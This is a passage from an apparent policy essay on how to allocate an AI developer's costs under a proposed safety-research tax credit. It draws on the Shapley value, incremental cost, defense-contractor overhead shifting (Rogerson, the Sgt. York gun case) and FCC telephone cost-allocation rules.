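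A legislature can accept some arbitrariness, so it could adopt the Shapley value as a convention, as it does a tax year, and everybody would know the rule in advance. But the principles behind the Shapley value concern fairness among users who share a bill. People designing a subsidy also need to know what the payment will lead a developer to do.

### What the credit would do at the margin

The developer will train the product model in any event, so the safety decision is whether to spend the extra $10 million on the training material that safety researchers want. The table compares the credit under each method with that $10 million.

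| Charge to safety | Amount | Credit at 25% | Credit as a share of the extra $10m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost only | $10m | $2.5m | 25% |
| Shapley value, or separable costs and remaining benefits | $27.5m | $6.9m | 69% |
| Stand-alone cost | $45m | $11.25m | 113% |
| Proportion to later use | $60m | $15m | 150% |

If the charge were proportional to later use, the developer would gain $5 million on the base model even if its researchers learned nothing from the extra material. A charge equal to the stand-alone cost passes both of Faulhaber's tests but would still pay the developer more than the cost of its decision. The tests protect users from one another but don't protect the public, which isn't a user. The Shapley share avoids overpayment here, but it turns a 25% credit into a 69% credit without a vote to raise the rate. Legislators who want to pay 69% can set that rate in the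 law and apply it to the incremental cost.

The methods also treat extra spending on the product differently. Suppose the developer spends another $100 million to make the model better at writing software, which safety research doesn't need. Both c(P) and c(P, S) rise by $100 million, so safety's incremental cost and its Shapley share stay the same. Under proportional charging, safety's bill rises by $16 million and the credit by $4 million, which would subsidize capabilities work.

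Proportional charging has the advantage of rewarding additional research. If the safety team ran another million chip-hours of experiments on otherwise idle chips, its share of the model's cost would grow by about $1.6 million and the credit by about $0.4 million. Under the other methods, more research would not increase the credit for the model once the developer has trained it. But the credit already covers the chip-hours themselves, and raising that payment would also reward more research, without depending on how much customers use the model. Under the proportional rule, safety's charge would also rise if customers left.

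Ramsey pricing, which economists favor for public utilities, also supports charging the safety team little. It sets a higher markup over marginal cost for users who would cut their use less if the price rose. Product teams would need the model at almost any internal price, whereas a safety team on a fixed budget might give up experiments, so products should carry nearly all of the disputed $35 million. Young notes that the method depends on knowing how users respond to prices, which firms often don't know.

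The incremental cost therefore seems the best basis for this kind of subsidy. It gives the developer the same 25% on extra training for safety as on a safety researcher's salary. The main objection is that it attributes none of the other $365 million to safety research. That would be wrong for a company that trained models mainly for safety research and sold access to them on the side. In such a company, the model for safety alone might cost $365 million, and safety's incremental cost would be correspondingly large.

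### Estimates that the claimant controls

Nobody will train the $45 million model, so its cost is only an estimate by the developer's engineers, whose employer gains if the figure is high. If the engineers decided that serious safety research needs a $200 million model, safety's Shapley share would rise from $27.5 million to $105 million and the credit from $6.9 million to $26 million. The ceiling would also rise to $200 million, so the $60 million charge that failed the test would pass.

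Such an estimate is hard to refute. A researcher could honestly say that a small model is useless for studying some failures, because they may appear only in very capable models, and that it is adequate for other experiments. In the Swedish case, a town's stand-alone cost was the cost of the cheapest way to supply it, including buying water from outside. For safety research, the options would include models that other developers let anyone download. For a study that could use one of these, the stand-alone cost of a base model is close to zero.

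A stand-alone cost makes no sense for tests of the developer's own product, because without the product there would be nothing to test. The rule that treats release testing as a product cost avoids this problem.

Incremental cost is an estimate too. If the engineers claimed that a model for products alone would have cost $345 million instead of $365 million, safety's incremental cost would triple to $30 million. A company can also change how it operates to pass the test. Baseman models a monopolist serving two markets and describes cases where the firm fails an incremental-cost test if it produces as cheaply as possible but passes with a different mix of inputs. An AI developer might buy expensive training material for its safety team when cheaper material would do.

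Economic theory suggests that a formula is unlikely to make the claimant honest. In Young's volume, Theodore Groves considers a firm whose divisions share a service such as computing and know their own needs better than headquarters does. He proves that no method of charging the divisions for the full cost of the service can both lead them to report their needs truthfully and result in the right amount of the service.

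A subsidy also reverses one of the arguments for the Shapley family of methods. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, considers product managers who try to reduce what headquarters charges them. He shows that only one symmetric method, the Aumann-Shapley version for goods in varying quantities, always charges a product less per unit when its marginal cost falls at every level of production. That rewards a manager for becoming more efficient. But a developer that receives a subsidy of a quarter of safety's charge wants the charge to be high, so under the same method it would gain by making safety's part of the run more expensive.

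The methods also differ in how many figures they need. With ten users, the Shapley value requires the cost of 1,023 different combinations, nearly all of them models that no one would train. The separable costs and remaining benefits method requires 21 figures. Charging safety only its incremental cost requires two: the actual cost of the run, which is in the accounts, and what the run would have cost without safety's additions. An auditor could check the second figure if the safety team had to file a request before training began, listing the material it wanted and the chip-hours this would take. The developer could still exaggerate the hours, but it would have to persuade its own training engineers to plan for them.

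### When safety research improves the product

Safety work can also benefit products. Suppose a $20 million safety project produces a way to make models follow instructions more faithfully, and the product team would have spent $8 million to get the same improvement. The project is a joint cost. For safety, its stand-alone cost is $20 million and its incremental cost is $12 million, since the company would have spent $8 million even without any interest in safety. The Shapley value assigns $16 million to safety and $4 million to products.

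Callen gives a similar example in which two projects increase each other's revenue. In their first year, one would bring in $278 alone and the other $94, but together they bring in $450. The Shapley value credits them with $317 and $133, so each gets half of the extra $78. Callen adds that few projects would earn the same if separated from the rest of the firm's assets, and safety research in a company that sells models certainly would not.

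A developer that charges its safety budget for the product's model, but doesn't charge the product budget for safety's findings, records only one side of the exchange. If it uses the Shapley value for both, the safety budget pays $27.5 million for the model and receives $4 million for the findings, a net charge of $23.5 million. Each further safety finding that helped the product would reduce the net charge.

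There is a case for leaving such discoveries out. A credit that shrank with each useful result would discourage sharing with the product team, as a benefit test for projects would. The developer would also supply the $8 million figure, and this time it would have a reason to make it small. The reverse flow is easier to ignore if safety is charged only the incremental cost of the base model, because safety then claims none of the disputed $35 million. Under any broader method, an official should ask for the value that flows in each direction.

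### Models that serve for several years

Developers may use a base model for years after training it, so they have to divide its cost among years as well as uses. Thomas developed his objection with this problem in mind. In another part of Callen's example, the first-year charge for a $1,000 asset is $178 if the accountant assumes the firm bought it before a second asset and $173 if he assumes the firm bought it after. The Shapley value is the average of the two charges.

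Charging by use works especially badly over time. Suppose the developer spreads the $375 million over three years, at $125 million a year. Customers soon move to a newer model, but the safety team keeps studying the old one to compare new results with earlier ones. Safety accounts for 16% of the old model's use in the first year, 30% in the second and 80% in the third. Its charges would be $20 million, $37.5 million and $100 million, or $157.5 million in total. The safety team's work in the third year causes almost none of the $100 million charged that year, because the developer spent the money long before and keeping the old model costs little more than storage.

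The developer could instead fix safety's share before the run and spread it over the years it expects to use the model. The $10 million of incremental cost would then add $3.3 million a year to the claim, whatever customers did. If the developer retired the model early, it could claim the remaining cost that year, but only if it had also stopped using the model for products.

New models sometimes start from old ones. If the developer continued training the same weights for another $100 million, only that $100 million would be a new cost, and the incremental part for safety would be whatever safety requests added to the cost of that second run. A company that put the new model's cost at $475 million and claimed safety's share of the whole amount would claim part of the first run twice. To prevent this, the tax authority could require a schedule for each model showing which earlier model it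 started from and how much of the earlier cost the developer has already claimed.

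## How overhead is shifted onto the activity that is paid for

The way a company allocates money it has already spent also affects what it spends next. If it allocates overhead according to labor, a manager can shift overhead onto an activity by moving people to it, and the company gains when someone else pays for that activity. In *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, a study for the research institute RAND, Rogerson (1992) worked out how large this incentive was for American defense contractors.

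### How $100 of waste brings in $150

A defense company usually sells some products at prices that follow its recorded costs and others at prices set by competition. It charges only a small part of its costs directly to products and spreads the rest as overhead, usually in proportion to direct labor, which is the pay of people working on one identifiable product.

In Rogerson's example, a company has $300 of overhead and makes one defense product and one commercial product, each with $100 of direct labor. The Pentagon pays exactly the recorded cost of the defense product, while the market sets the price of the commercial one. The company then wastes $100 on the defense product and records it as labor.

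| | Defense product | Commercial product |
|---|---|---|
| Labor before the waste | $100 | $100 |
| Overhead before | $150 | $150 |
| Recorded cost before | $250 | $250 |
| Labor after the waste | $200 | $100 |
| Overhead after | $200 | $100 |
| Recorded cost after | $400 | $200 |

The Pentagon's bill rises by $150, so the company gets back the $100 it wasted and another $50. The extra $50 is overhead that the company used to allocate to the commercial product.

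The first dollar wasted on labor brings in the most, $1.75, because each dollar of labor carries $1.50 of overhead at that point and half of that overhead comes from the commercial product. After the company has wasted $100, the next dollar brings in only about $1.33.

Other analysts had noticed that contractors behaved as if higher costs raised their profits, and they blamed the Pentagon's practice of setting profit as a percentage of cost. Rogerson thinks that practice adds perhaps two cents to the dollar at most, and his example has no profit margin at all. A company without commercial customers can also shift overhead between two defense contracts if one has a captive buyer and the other faces competition.

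The company doesn't have to lie to do this. It can tell the Pentagon in advance how much labor it will use, spend the money and charge it to the right contract. Auditors are fairly good at checking whether a company spent what it said it would, but much worse at judging whether the spending was necessary.

### Estimates from four aerospace companies

The general result needs three quantities. R is the overhead that the company spreads for each dollar of direct labor. For any one product, p is the part of an extra dollar of recorded cost that comes back through its price. A is the average of p over all the company's products, weighted by labor. An extra dollar of labor on a product then changes profit by:

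R × (p − A) − (1 − p)

The first term is the gain from moving R dollars of overhead from the average product to this one, and the last is the part of the dollar that the company doesn't recover through the price. In this simple model, a company never profits from wasting materials, because spending more on them doesn't shift overhead onto the product. It doesn't profit from wasting overhead either, because it has to spread the waste over every product.

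Rogerson estimated R from the 1987 accounts of General Dynamics' Fort Worth division, Grumman, McDonnell and Northrop. Direct labor was about 20% of their costs and overhead 28%. The companies allocated 99 cents of factory and engineering overhead to each dollar of direct labor. They also had a pool for central administration and independent research, which they spread over total cost. This added about 18 cents, bringing total overhead to $1.17 per dollar of labor.

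Commercial work made up about 17% of a typical contractor's business. If government prices rose by a dollar for each extra dollar of cost and commercial prices did not rise at all, A would be 0.83. An extra dollar of labor on a fully reimbursed contract would then bring in $1.20. If prices on half of the government work rose by only 50 cents for each extra dollar of cost, A would fall to 0.62 and the extra dollar of labor would bring in $1.44.

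The overhead figures are well supported: a separate sample of 5,434 contracts gave a total of $1.09 per labor dollar, compared with $1.17. But Rogerson had no data on how prices responded to costs, and calls the assumption behind the $1.44 figure "fairly arbitrary". The estimates also measure how much a company could gain from the first dollar of extra labor, not how much labor companies wasted, which depends on how closely auditors watched and how easily managers could change the work.

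### Automation, subcontracting and a $436 hammer

A company gains more by using more labor and less of something else on a reimbursed contract than by wasting money. This shifts the same overhead onto the contract, and the company gets useful work for what it spends. On the same assumptions, replacing a dollar of materials with a dollar of labor on a reimbursed contract would earn the company 19 to 41 cents.

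Replacing a dollar of overhead, such as the cost of a machine, with labor on the reimbursed product would earn the company 39 to 82 cents. This swap earns more because the company had been spreading the machine's cost over all its products, but it charges the worker's pay entirely to the reimbursed one. Rogerson therefore predicts that contractors will automate defense production too little and commercial production too much.

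He also expects them to make too many defense parts themselves. A part bought from a subcontractor counts as material, while the same part made in-house requires labor and is charged overhead. This gain is smaller, at 8 to 17 cents on the dollar, because making more parts also creates some new overhead.

Both predictions fit what Pentagon officials complained about at the time, but so do other explanations. Contractors may have bought few machines because the government wouldn't promise them long-term work, and they may have kept parts in-house to learn a new technology. In 1987 the Pentagon raised the normal return it allowed on factory equipment to about 36%. The labor rule could explain why the rate was so high. If the rule made workers 40% more attractive than machines, a company whose capital really cost 26% would need a return of about 36% to choose correctly between them. But officials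 may also have made a mistake, or the risks may have been very high.

Rogerson applies the same reasoning to the spare-parts scandals of the 1980s, when the Pentagon paid very high prices for ordinary tools. One contractor bought a hammer for $9 and recorded $130 of labor for handling and inspecting it. Overhead charged on that labor added about $240, and profit brought the price to $436. Defenders pointed out that such prices matched recorded costs, and critics had no good answer. They could have replied that a contractor whose price follows its costs has little reason to limit the labor it spends on handling and inspection.

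Recorded savings can mislead in the same way. The Pentagon sometimes bought a missile from two competing companies, and the missile's recorded cost seemed to fall. Part of that drop may have come from the companies moving overhead to their other defense contracts, where the government still paid for it.

### The same arithmetic for a tax credit

The defense product in the example behaves like an activity with a 100% credit, because the government returns every recorded dollar. A safety subsidy would return less. Let s be the rate of the credit, L the developer's total labor cost, O the overhead it spreads by labor, and x the share of labor that it records as safety work. Its claim is:

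xL + xO

Suppose the developer relabels a dollar of pay from capabilities to safety without changing anyone's work. Total labor stays the same, so the claim grows by the dollar itself and by the O/L of overhead that follows it. The credit grows by:

s × (1 + O/L)

A newly spent dollar of safety pay attracts less. It adds to total labor, which slightly lowers the overhead that every labor dollar carries, including those already in the safety account. The credit grows by:

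s × (1 + (O/L) × (1 − x))

The hypothetical developer spends $600 million on labor and $1,200 million on everything else. If it allocates all of the $1,200 million in proportion to labor, O/L is 2. Safety accounts for 10% of its labor, so with a 25% credit the developer receives 75 cents for a dollar of existing labor relabeled as safety and 70 cents for a dollar of new safety labor.

Relabeling a researcher who costs $600,000 would raise the credit by $450,000. Hiring one to do nothing useful would raise it by $420,000, $180,000 less than she costs. Such a hire therefore loses money at a 25% credit rate, but would be profitable at any rate above about 36% (1 divided by 2.8). If the company can also deduct her pay at the 21% corporate tax rate, the threshold falls to about 28%, unless the law reduces the deduction by the amount of the credit. Relabeling adds no expense, so it is profitable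 at any credit rate, though the company risks getting caught.

Replacing computation with people is profitable well below the 36% threshold. Suppose a safety team does by hand a task it could give to AI agents, and the company buys a dollar less of chip time. That saving reduces the claim by only 10 cents, because safety was charged a tenth of the cluster's cost, while each dollar of pay adds $2.80 to the claim. The developer could spend $3.25 on people to save that dollar and still break even. Its safety work would then be less automated than its capabilities work, even if both teams had access to the same agents.

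If the developer allocates the cost of the $1,000 million cluster by chip-hours used, it spreads only the $200 million of shared services by labor, and O/L falls to one third.

| With a 25% credit | All $1,200m spread by labor | Only $200m of services spread by labor |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for a relabeled dollar of pay | 75 cents | 33 cents |
| Credit for a new dollar of pay | 70 cents | 33 cents |
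| Credit rate above which wasted pay is profitable | 36% | 77% |
| Pay the developer could spend to save $1 of chip time and break even | $3.25 | $1.11 |

If no overhead were allocated along with it, a dollar of honestly reported pay would bring in 25 cents, so most of the distortion would disappear. The rest would come from security, internal software and administration, which are hard to meter.

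The incentive to shift unmetered overhead also grows as companies automate. Rogerson cites a forecast that manufacturing labor at the aerospace companies would fall to 27% of its level by 2020, which would make the incentive about 3.7 times as strong. If the invented developer halved its payroll and kept the same chips, O/L would double to 4. At a 25% credit, the developer would then earn $1.25 for each payroll dollar it relabeled and $1.15 for each new one it spent, so it would profit from hiring people to do nothing.

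### Remedies and their limits

Rogerson's preferred remedy is to charge more costs directly. If the four aerospace companies had charged half of their indirect labor to particular products, factory and engineering overhead would have fallen from 99 cents per labor dollar to 73 cents. Charging half of the data processing and miscellaneous costs as well would have brought it to 64 cents. Buildings and equipment made up almost half of this overhead, so the largest gains would have come from charging products for machine use by the hour.

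He warns, though, that a company might then waste machine-hours instead of labor. The danger is greater for an AI developer because running an otherwise idle chip costs little. A safety job with priority earns about 70 cents of credit per chip-hour at the 25% rate and uses about 10 cents of electricity, so even a 4% credit would make a pointless job profitable. Pricing leftover hours at the cost of their electricity would help only until the developer submitted its pointless jobs with priority, so an auditor would still have to check some of them to see whether anyone used the results.

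The wording of the rules also matters. The Cost Accounting Standards define a direct cost as one that a contractor identifies with a particular contract, while the general procurement regulations refer to a cost that it can identify. Pentagon auditors argued that the second wording required contractors to charge every cost directly if they could. According to Rogerson, the courts disagreed and left the choice to the contractor. A safety credit that copied the wording of the Cost Accounting Standards would give developers the same choice over metering.

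A duty to charge everything possible directly would also be costly, because auditors might insist on records that cost more than they are worth. Rogerson suggests a financial incentive instead. The government could add about 1% to the direct costs it reimburses and take about two thirds of a percent off indirect ones, and each company would then decide which records were worth keeping. A safety credit would need to use this incentive carefully, because a developer might earn the bonus by calling a shared cost direct without measuring anything.

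The government could also pay for some shared costs separately and keep them out of product costs. This would work for central administration and independent research, which companies already record in separate accounts, but not for the excess capacity and shared processes inside a factory. In the four aerospace companies, it would have lowered the overhead that each dollar of labor attracted from $1.17 to $0.99. Officials would still need to decide what fraction of the administration to pay for, and if they based it on the share of labor used for government work, extra labor would again bring in extra money.

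### Ceilings on independent research

Under the system Rogerson describes, the Pentagon negotiated with each company a yearly ceiling on what it spent on independent research and preparing bids. Pentagon staff considered how useful the planned projects might be to the military when they set the ceiling. Spending up to the ceiling counted as a legitimate cost of the company's contracts, and the company paid for anything above it.

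Suppose a company spent $1.5 million on research against a ceiling of $1 million, and 70% of its business was for the Pentagon. It could charge $700,000 to defense contracts, but the amount it recovered depended on how closely each contract's price followed its costs. Nobody knew how large the subsidy was for any one company. Rogerson considered this a serious defect and recommended an open payment, such as 70 cents for every research dollar up to the first million. A tax credit has the same advantage because the law states its rate. Part of that advantage is lost if the claim can include overhead. If all overhead is allocated by labor, the invented developer's 25% credit is worth 70 cents for each additional dollar of pay.

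One argument for hiding the money in overhead was that Congress would interfere more with research if it had to vote for the payments. Rogerson doubted this, because Congress already approved the ceilings.

Congress abolished the negotiated ceilings in the defense authorization act for fiscal years 1992 and 1993. After a transition of about three years, contractors could recover all reasonable research costs through overhead if the work was of potential interest to the Defense Department. Companies no longer had to bargain over a yearly figure, but they could also gain more by moving costs into research accounts, because a company that would previously have recovered nothing above its ceiling could now recover part of each additional dollar. The charges that led to the Newport News and ATK Thiokol disputes date from after the change.

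### The air-defense gun that General Dynamics built

The best-known prosecution over research accounts began with a contract price that was too low. In the 1970s the U.S. Army wanted an anti-aircraft gun that could travel with its tanks, and it planned to have two companies build competing prototypes for about $60 million each. Bruce Chafin, a congressional investigator, testified that Congress found this too expensive and that the Army arbitrarily cut the figure to $39 million (U.S. House of Representatives, *Securities Laws Enforcement and Defense Contractors*, 1988). An Army contract specialist later told prosecutors that $39 million "was not enough and everyone knew it". The Army chose General Dynamics and Ford Aerospace in November 1977.

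General Dynamics spent more than the contract paid, recording losses on the gun of nearly $7 million in 1978 and $6 million in 1979, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Director of NASA, 3 Others Indicted*. Pentagon auditors referred the matter to the Justice Department in 1983, and in December 1985 a grand jury indicted the company and four present or former executives. One of them, James Beggs, had since become head of NASA. A company spokesman called the case a dispute over accounting judgments that belonged in a civil forum.

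The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Chief Beggs Enters Not Guilty Plea* reported that the indictment alleged General Dynamics had moved $7.5 million of losses into other government-funded accounts, for independent research and bid preparation, and that this cost the government $3.2 million. On those figures, the company would have recovered about 43 cents of each dollar it moved. It would not have needed to waste anything to gain from this, because the fixed-price contract would have covered none of the overrun.

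Prosecutors dropped the charges in June 1987. They had treated the contract as a promise to deliver working prototypes for a fixed price, which would have made the extra work a contract cost. General Dynamics replied that it had promised only its "best efforts" within the $39 million. Prosecutors had called that reading a smoke screen, but the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Prosecution in Sgt. York Gun Fraud Case* describes documents that supported it. Army negotiators had deleted "best efforts" from the contract, then restored it when the bidders objected. Some Pentagon analysts had warned that the wording would let a company deliver a "bucket of bolts". If the contract didn't require finished prototypes, the company may have been entitled to charge the work beyond $39 million as independent research.

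There was also trouble finding a victim. Several Army officials told prosecutors they had expected the companies to cover the shortfall from research and bid accounts. One said the government "closes its eyes" when a contractor does this. The auditors who reported the company had known nothing of it. Chafin told the U.S. House of Representatives that Army staff had deliberately avoided discussing with the companies what would happen after the $39 million ran out.

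The case cost far more than the alleged loss. General Dynamics spent about $21 million on its defense, much of which it could bill to the government, and Beggs lost his job at NASA. The company later sued over the auditors' work and won more than $25 million, but an appeals court reversed the award. Ford won the production contract for the gun, and the Defense Secretary canceled the program in 1985.

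A tax authority could get into the same position. If a developer charged a generous share of its overhead to safety work and officials accepted this for several years without comment, they would struggle to call the next year's claim fraudulent. The developer's defense would be even stronger if the officials wanted a large safety program they could cite, as the Army wanted its gun.

### Other charging disputes

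The House investigators found the same difficulty in other cases. The Army awarded Bell Helicopter a contract even though government auditors had already reviewed eight aspects of the company's accounting system and failed it on all eight. By 1987 a grand jury was examining alleged mischarging by Bell, estimated at up to $108 million, and Chafin expected the company to argue that the Army had known about its accounting all along.

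The dispute at the engine maker Pratt & Whitney was over costs in its 1981 overhead claim, which included air-conditioner rebates for employees and a $65,500 donation to an Oklahoma art center. An Air Force general whose base bought the company's parts had suggested the donation. Prosecutors declined the case because government staff must have known that the company included such costs every year.

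An AI developer would gain little from doing the same. If it added a dollar of unnecessary spending to its shared services, 10 cents would be allocated to safety and the credit would rise by 2.5 cents. It would gain more by moving costs it already has to pay, such as part of its legal fees or marketing, into the shared pool. Each dollar moved would also return 2.5 cents, but without any extra spending. Moving $100 million would bring in $2.5 million.

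Later disputes have involved allocation methods as well as labels. In a 2013 case before the Court of Federal Claims, the government sought about $80 million plus interest from Sikorsky over how the company had divided indirect costs among contracts for aircraft and spare parts. Sikorsky won at trial and on appeal. When the rules allow more than one method, the government can pay far more than it expected without anyone falsifying a timesheet, and have no claim to recover the money.

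### Looking for cost shifting in company profits

These cases show that some companies shifted costs, or at least that auditors thought so, but not how common the practice was. Researchers have looked for it in the profits that contractors report. McGowan and Vendrzyk (2002), in *The Relation between Cost Shifting and Segment Profitability in the Defense-Contracting Industry*, tested whether contractors had earned unusually high profits on government work in the 1980s because they shifted common overhead onto government contracts. They found this explanation in Rogerson's work and in two other papers from 1992, one by Thomas and Tung and one by Lichtenberg.

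McGowan and Vendrzyk confirmed that profits on government work were unusually high from 1984 to 1989, when contractors faced relatively little competition, but they found no evidence that cost shifting was the reason. They also found none when they looked separately at the 100 largest contractors, which were the most likely to have the market power to shift costs. They concluded that the high profits probably had causes other than accounting.

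This is good evidence against one explanation of the profits, but weaker evidence against cost shifting itself, because the profit from shifting may appear elsewhere. In the two-product example, the defense product's price equals its recorded cost both before and after the waste, so its profit is zero both times. The $50 gain appears on the commercial product, whose recorded cost falls from $250 to $200 while its price stays the same. A researcher who looked only at government profits would see no change. Rogerson's argument also concerns inefficient production, and he leaves open whether defense prices were too high overall.

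The result is still evidence against assuming that every contractor fully exploits the incentive. If shifting had been easy and widespread, and the Pentagon had also added a profit margin to recorded costs, some of the effect should have appeared in profits on government work. Managers may not have noticed the incentive, which Rogerson believed nobody had described in the literature on defense procurement. Auditors may have stopped some of those who did notice, and engineers may have refused to run a factory inefficiently just to shift overhead.

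A more direct test would compare the mix of labor, machines and purchased parts on contracts whose prices depend on cost with the mix on similar contracts whose prices don't. For a safety credit, the equivalent test would compare the staff time and chip time a developer uses on safety experiments with what it uses on similar capabilities experiments. If its safety teams did by hand what its capabilities teams gave to AI agents, and nothing about the research explained the difference, the allocation rule would be a likely cause.

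## Separating the activity or allocating its costs: telephone and electricity companies

American telephone regulators spent decades considering whether a company should run the two activities together at all, a question defense auditors could mostly avoid. The regulators first divided the cost of shared equipment, later made some companies put competitive services into separate subsidiaries, and then returned to dividing costs under stricter rules.

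### Why a regulated monopoly shifts costs

Regulators traditionally set a monopoly's prices to cover its recorded costs plus a permitted return on investment. Suppose a telephone company also sells voice mail at a price set by competition. If the company moves $10 million of shared costs from voice mail to telephone service, the regulator lets it raise telephone rates enough to collect another $10 million. Voice mail revenue stays the same, so the company gains $10 million at its telephone customers' expense. A 25% safety credit creates a similar but weaker incentive, since an AI company would gain $2.5 million by moving $10 million of shared costs from capabilities to safety.

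Brennan (1990), in *Cross-Subsidization and Cost Misallocation by Regulated Monopolists*, analyzes this tactic and a subtler one, in which the company picks a technology because of how regulators will divide its cost. Suppose it could run voice mail on a separate machine for $6 million or enlarge its telephone switch for $8 million. If regulators charge 70% of the cost of enlarging the switch to telephone service, voice mail bears only $2.4 million. The company therefore prefers to enlarge the switch, which wastes $2 million. Both tactics raise prices in the regulated market and make production in the unregulated one inefficient.

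Price caps weaken the incentive to shift costs between accounts. *Diversification Incentives under "Price-Based" and "Cost-Based" Regulation* (Braeutigam and Panzar, 1989) compares how price caps and cost-based regulation affect misreporting, the choice of technology and the decision to enter competitive markets. Under a cap, a telephone company may charge up to a fixed price regardless of the costs it reports, so moving $10 million between accounts brings in no extra revenue.

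But the incentive returns if the regulator looks at recorded costs when it resets the cap. If it resets the cap every four years using a single year's costs, a $10 million shift in that year could raise revenue by $10 million in each of the next four.

Electricity companies have the same opportunity when they own a transmission monopoly and also sell the power they generate in a competitive market. Graniere (1996) warned that a utility whose transmission profits are regulated would want to shift generation costs to transmission, and that it could do so because it knows more about its costs than the regulator does. In some circumstances, it would also gain by artificially raising its transmission costs.

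### *Smith v. Illinois Bell*

In 1923 the Illinois Commerce Commission cut the rates for several kinds of coin-operated telephone service. The Illinois Bell Telephone Company sued, arguing that the new rates were so low that they confiscated its property. The company kept charging the old rates during the case, and by January 1930 it held more than $11 million that it would have to refund if it lost.

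The company's lines in Chicago carried both local and interstate calls, but the state could set prices only for calls within Illinois. The company assigned all the equipment between a customer's telephone and the long-distance switchboard to service within the state, because that equipment was difficult to divide. It calculated that half of 1% of its subscribers' calls went to other states and that interstate service used 3.62% of its Chicago property.

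In *Smith v. Illinois Bell Tel. Co.* (1930), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a proper division. "Extreme nicety is not required," Chief Justice Hughes wrote, but the company could not completely ignore how the property was actually used, because local service would then bear an undue burden. Counting calls would not be enough, because a long-distance call might take more time and labor than a local one.

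A customer's telephone line resembles a base model in that every use needs the whole of it. *Smith* is still a weak objection to charging safety research only the model's incremental cost, because the Court wanted to protect local telephone customers from paying for interstate calls and to keep each government within its own field of regulation. If a developer charges most of a base model to its products, the company bears the cost, as it would have without any subsidy, and no captive customers have to pay for it.

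The Court left the method to others. Telephone companies have separated their costs since that decision, according to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 1997), which regulates interstate telephone service. *Controlling Cross-Subsidy Between Regulated and Competitive Services* (GAO, 1987), a study by Congress's audit office, describes hundreds of cost categories, some divided by measures such as "conversation minute miles". The FCC said its manual contained unavoidable inaccuracies and deliberate policy choices, and did not assign true economic costs.

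### Separate subsidiaries

By the 1960s telephone companies wanted to sell computer services over their networks. In the first of its three Computer Inquiries, which began in 1966, the FCC left data processing unregulated but required telephone companies to sell it through separate subsidiaries. In the second, decided in 1980, it imposed a similar requirement on AT&T, then the dominant telephone company, for "enhanced" services that processed or stored customers' information.

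AT&T's subsidiary had to:

- elect its own officers and keep its own books
- employ its own operating, installation and maintenance staff
- do its own marketing
- buy transmission from AT&T at the published price

Neither company could write software for the other. AT&T could do other research for the subsidiary if the subsidiary paid the full cost, and the two could share administrative services under an approved plan. The FCC thought this arrangement would make cost shifting easier to detect, because each deal between the companies would appear in two sets of books, but it did not think AT&T would be any less eager to shift costs.

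Someone still has to divide the existing business before the separation begins. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven regional companies in 1984. Racster (1982) wrote that each local company should keep exactly the costs its services required. But several services shared many of the costs, and some equipment could not be split, so the local companies might end up with capacity they didn't need.

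The cost of separation depends on how much the businesses would otherwise share. The FCC found that selling telephones and other customer equipment through a separate subsidiary cost the regional telephone companies little, because they gained little from combining equipment sales with telephone service. Separation cost more for enhanced services, which ran over the network and could use computers installed beside its switches. According to the FCC's *Computer III Remand Proceedings* (1990), a federal appeals court agreed that separation had raised the prices of enhanced services, driven some off the market and prevented others from appearing.

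The FCC dropped the requirement in its third inquiry, in May 1986. In return, the companies had to give competitors equal access to their networks, disclose planned network changes and follow detailed rules for allocating costs.

### The Joint Cost Order

Those rules came in December 1986. The FCC had reason to want a general procedure, because from 1965 to 1981 it had tried to settle how AT&T should divide interstate costs among its regulated services. Its staff and AT&T disagreed about the basic approach. The commissioners rejected the method the staff chose from seven and adopted another, but AT&T then failed to produce a satisfactory manual for it. An interim manual finally divided the costs among four broad categories.

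The Joint Cost Order set out the methods in order of preference:

1. An unregulated service that uses a regulated one pays the published price.
2. If a cost serves only one side of the business, the company charges it there.
3. The company divides shared costs by a direct measure of what causes them, such as hours of machine use.
4. If it has no direct measure, it uses an indirect one. It might divide the purchasing department by the number of orders each side places.
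5. It divides whatever remains in proportion to the expenses it has already charged to each side.

The FCC expected a well-designed manual to deal with 80 to 90% of costs before the last step. The hypothetical AI developer would fall short because chip-hours and timesheets can't show how much of its $200 million of shared services or its $375 million base model to charge to safety. Together, those two costs make up about 32% of its $1,800 million in spending.

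Under a special rule for shared plant and equipment, the company had to forecast each side's use over the equipment's life and charge the unregulated side for its highest expected share. If voice mail would use 5% of a new switch at first and 30% later, the voice-mail business paid 30% of the cost from the start. Telephone customers therefore didn't pay for capacity that the company had bought for future voice-mail use, even if the voice-mail business never grew.

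If the rule were applied to a safety credit, it would charge products for their highest forecast share of the cluster and safety for the rest. Suppose a company expected safety to use 12% of the cluster in the first year, 10% in the second and 6% in the third. It could claim 6%, or $60 million, each year. If the credit followed each year's share instead, the company could claim $120 million in the first year. The rule would stop a company from filling a new cluster with safety jobs until its products were ready. But the company makes the forecast, so it could forecast a high safety share for every year. An auditor would have to compare the forecast with the logs later and recover any excess.

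The order also settled a dispute about shared costs in general. Some regional companies wanted to charge unregulated services only their incremental cost. The FCC refused, because telephone customers might then pay for everything that regulated and unregulated services shared. It required the companies to divide all their costs, including overhead, so that unregulated services paid part of the shared costs. The companies objected that they might have to give up a service that earned more than it added to costs but less than the total costs allocated to it.

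Under the incremental rule, the regional companies' customers would have paid the common costs. A safety credit that uses the same rule leaves those costs with the developer.

About 50 large companies had to file manuals explaining how they would treat each account. A draft for Southwestern Bell was more than 100 pages long, but it still recommended dividing officers' salaries in an "intuitively logical manner". In the manuals they filed in 1987, the regional companies proposed using the last method for many executive and administrative costs. The FCC sent the manuals back because the companies could assign many of those costs more directly.

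Each large company also had to hire an outside accounting firm every year to confirm that its figures followed its manual. The firm could not be one that had helped write the manual. But as one accounting firm pointed out, the auditor assumes that the manual is adequate, so the FCC still had to judge whether the results were reasonable.

### Dealings between affiliates

Separate companies can shift costs through the prices they charge each other. The Supreme Court had already faced this problem in *Smith*. AT&T owned about 99% of both Illinois Bell and Western Electric, which made nearly all of Illinois Bell's equipment. Illinois Bell could show that Western Electric charged it less than other manufacturers would, and that Western Electric's average profit over 14 years was no more than 7%. The Court found neither fact sufficient, because Western Electric had a nearly guaranteed market and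 large sales elsewhere. The lower court therefore had to find out what Western Electric earned specifically on its sales to Bell companies.

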